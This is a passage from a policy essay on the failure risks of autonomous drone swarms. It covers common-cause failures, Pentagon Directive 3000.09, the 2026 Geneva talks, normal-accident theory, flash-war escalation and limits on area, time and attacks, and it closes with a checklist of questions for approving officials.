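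Scharre describes an older case that fits the definition of a common-cause failure more closely. Eight F-22 fighters were making their first deployment to the Pacific when they crossed the International Date Line and all their onboard computer systems shut down. The designers knew about the date line but had not found its effect on the software in testing.

### How secrecy distorts the record

The full Patriot review is classified, and its public summary says that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The drone-boat accidents became public through unnamed sources and leaked videos. Incidents that kill friendly troops or happen in front of witnesses are probably much more likely to become known than near misses or mistaken attacks in enemy territory.

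Incomplete public reporting can distort proportions as well as totals. Suppose there are five fatal incidents and 20 near misses, but the public learns of only four fatal incidents and one near miss. In the public record, 80% of incidents are fatal, when the true figure is 20%. Someone using that record would overestimate how deadly a typical incident is and greatly underestimate how often the systems go wrong.

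Successful missions are often secret too, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Figures from current wars don't provide one either. Those from Ukraine, for example, are mostly counts of hits and interceptions, and don't include how many drones attacked the wrong target or flew in a coordinated group. An approving official with access to classified records should ask for the near misses and the number of missions, and shouldn't treat a short list of public accidents as evidence of safety.

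### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its first version, from 2012, was meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". Scharre quotes the definition, which covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

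The 2023 version requires weapons to work as intended, stay within a geographical area, allow someone to terminate their use, and withstand manipulation by an opponent, according to a June letter from US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) to the defence secretary. The 2012 version listed degraded communications among the causes of failure, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from choosing new targets by itself after losing contact with its operator.

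A developer could try to meet all these requirements by testing one weapon at a time. None of the requirements in Gallego's summary explicitly mentions tests of the whole group, although a reviewer could demand them under the broad aim of limiting the consequences of failure. The lost-contact rule also affects a group differently. One drone that stops choosing targets leaves a small gap in a defence, but jamming that cuts contact with 40 drones could leave a base unprotected.

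A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public one. Gallego worries that a rushed revision could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire. He also asks whether opponents might deliberately provoke an incident, since one that killed civilians in a host country could lead to the United States losing its bases there.

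Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the 2023 directive showed the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours a narrower update, partly because people often confuse the directive's categories. For a group, the update could require evidence at the largest size that commanders intend to use.

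### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 their review conference failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide later whether it is binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

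The draft's wording weakened during the final night of the conference. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about 2 am the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 am both expressions had gone. The result guarantees no new obligation for anyone approving a weapon, although the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward.

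The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), shows what such an instrument might contain. It would have states limit the types of target that a weapon can attack by itself, and the duration, area and number of those attacks. It also calls for a timely way to deactivate weapons and tests that include realistic simulations. States had agreed to this wording only provisionally, and later drafts followed in 2026.

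The draft doesn't mention swarms, but its description of an autonomous weapon refers to a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons" and other components. A swarm that chooses targets jointly could count as one such combination, in which case the limits and tests would apply to the whole group. Forty drones that share only their software would probably count as 40 separate weapons. If each weapon were limited to ten attacks, the drones could legally make 400 in total. Nobody would have to test what happens if they all have the same flaw.

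States also disagree about what human control means. In a United Nations transcript, Turkey insists that the expert group's final report should not be read as requiring constant, direct control over every phase of a weapon's use. Constant control of every drone in a large swarm would be impractical. A requirement that someone can halt the whole group within a stated time would be easier to test.

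### Whether accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have accidents however carefully people run them. These "normal accidents" happen in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways (complexity) and in which one failure quickly causes the next (tight coupling). His main example was the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which Scharre recounts in detail.

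Moisture from a leaking seal reached an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

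Those delays affect the damage calculation because the time to halt includes the time people need to understand what is happening. The 40 drones in the example would use up all their missiles in eight minutes. If their operators were as confused as those at Three Mile Island, being able to send a halt order would hardly help.

The theory's weakness is that it predicts accidents but not how often they will happen. If an armed group has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident on each mission, 10,000 missions a year would produce one accident a century on average. At one in a thousand, they would produce ten a year. Accidents are "inevitable" at both rates, but an official would treat the two very differently. Scharre replies that designers of complex systems often can't estimate the rate in advance, which is a good reason to limit the damage from each accident as well as its probability.

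Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company that ran a nuclear plant. They found that constant training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation allowed people to run dangerous, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few serious accidents. On a carrier's flight deck, for example, even a low-ranking sailor can call off a landing.

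This is evidence against treating accidents as beyond anyone's control, but it applies only partly to armed swarms. Carrier crews practise the same operations every day, and people can see an aircraft approaching and wave it off. A swarm may act faster than its operators can follow, and operators get little practice against an opponent's newest tactics. The Patriot crews were trained and disciplined too, but they had learned in training to rely on software poorly suited to the war they were fighting.

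Such organisations also take years to build. The United States is only now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the defence secretary proposed in October 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners received near-term deadlines two months later. The command may become very good at this work, but it doesn't yet have a long safety record to use as evidence.

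### When two swarms respond to each other

Scharre has also warned of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crashes in which automated trading makes share prices collapse within minutes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes opposing systems escalating too fast for people to control. Each side has a reason to make its system faster, because a slower one may lose.

Suppose each attack provokes, on average, r attacks from the other side five seconds later. As with drones that cause new conflicts by dodging, the exchange dies out if r is below 1. If r is 1.2, each wave of attacks is larger than the last. After one minute, a wave is about nine times as large as the first, and after three minutes it would be about 700 times as large if the ammunition lasted.

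Neither side can measure r by testing only its own weapons, because r depends on both sides' weapons. If one side answers each attack with 0.6 attacks on average and the other with 1.5, each full round trip multiplies the number of attacks by 0.9, so the exchange shrinks. If the second side changes its software and answers with 2, the factor becomes 1.2 and the exchange escalates, even though the first side's swarm has not changed.

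There is no known case of a flash war, and the comparison with share trading is imperfect. A drone flying at 40 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cover two kilometres, which slows each round of attack and response and gives commanders some time. However, stock exchanges can suspend trading for everyone and cancel mistaken trades, while opposing armies have no shared authority to halt them and can't undo an attack. The risk is speculative but serious enough to justify a simple precaution, such as requiring human approval after a set number of automatic responses. An opponent can exploit this limit by deliberately provoking that many responses, then attacking when the defender needs approval to respond.

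Patrols during a crisis need particular care. Scharre notes that launching a single-use weapon is already a decision to use force, but a drone that can return may patrol before any fighting has begun. If the drone can attack without human approval, the armed forces have also given it the power to start the fighting.

### Limits on area, time and targets

Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Israeli Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can hit only one target, but if their software mistakes a civilian radar for an enemy one, the Harpy has about 33 times as long to find a civilian radar to attack.

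Suppose that, once in every 50 hours of searching, such a weapon comes across a radar it would wrongly attack. The chance of a wrong attack is then about 0.15% for one HARM and 5% for one Harpy. Forty Harpies would make about two wrong attacks on average. A drone that searched for 24 hours would have a 38% chance of making at least one wrong attack, and could make more than one if it carried several missiles.

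The main advantage of time and area limits over testing is that they work even when nobody knows which flaw will appear. How well they protect depends on how each drone enforces them. An area limit fails if the drone's position data is wrong, and an opponent may be able to falsify that data for a whole group. A time limit that runs on each drone's own clock is harder to defeat. Target limits are the least dependable safeguard against misidentification because the system can put a friendly target in a permitted category, as happened with the Patriots.

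A limit on the total number of attacks is difficult to enforce when the drones cannot communicate, because no drone can track how many attacks the others have made. The commander can instead divide the total before launch. If the group may make 20 attacks before a person has to renew its permission, 20 of the 40 drones can be allowed one attack each while the others only observe. The group will sometimes fail to attack a real target because the nearest drone is not permitted to. Commanders defending against a large attack may find this unacceptable, but in a quiet area or a crisis the limit is usually worth the missed targets.

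### Questions for the approving official

The official should have written answers to these questions, with the evidence attached:

1. How many wrong attacks could the whole group make before a halt takes effect? Who measured the halt time, and did the measurement include noticing the error?
2. Have testers run the group at its full size, among realistic numbers of friendly forces and civilians?
3. Which software, data and services do the members share, and what could a flaw in each make them attack?
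4. What happens if every member loses contact at once, or receives the same false position?
5. Do the limits on area, time and attacks apply to the group as a whole, and can the members enforce them without communicating?
6. Who can halt the group, whom would a halt leave unprotected, and is there an option short of a full stop?
7. How does the group respond to other autonomous forces, including allied ones, and what prevents an exchange from growing?
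8. Could an opponent provoke a wrong attack on purpose, and have allies whose territory the group will cross been briefed?
9. How many incidents and near misses has this type of weapon had, including classified ones, and in how many missions?
10. Which changes to the software, group size or operating area cancel the approval?

If the developer has evidence only for a single drone, the official can still approve a small number of drones by assuming that they all fail together and nobody can stop them. If each drone carries four missiles and the limit is ten wrong attacks, the official can approve two drones.
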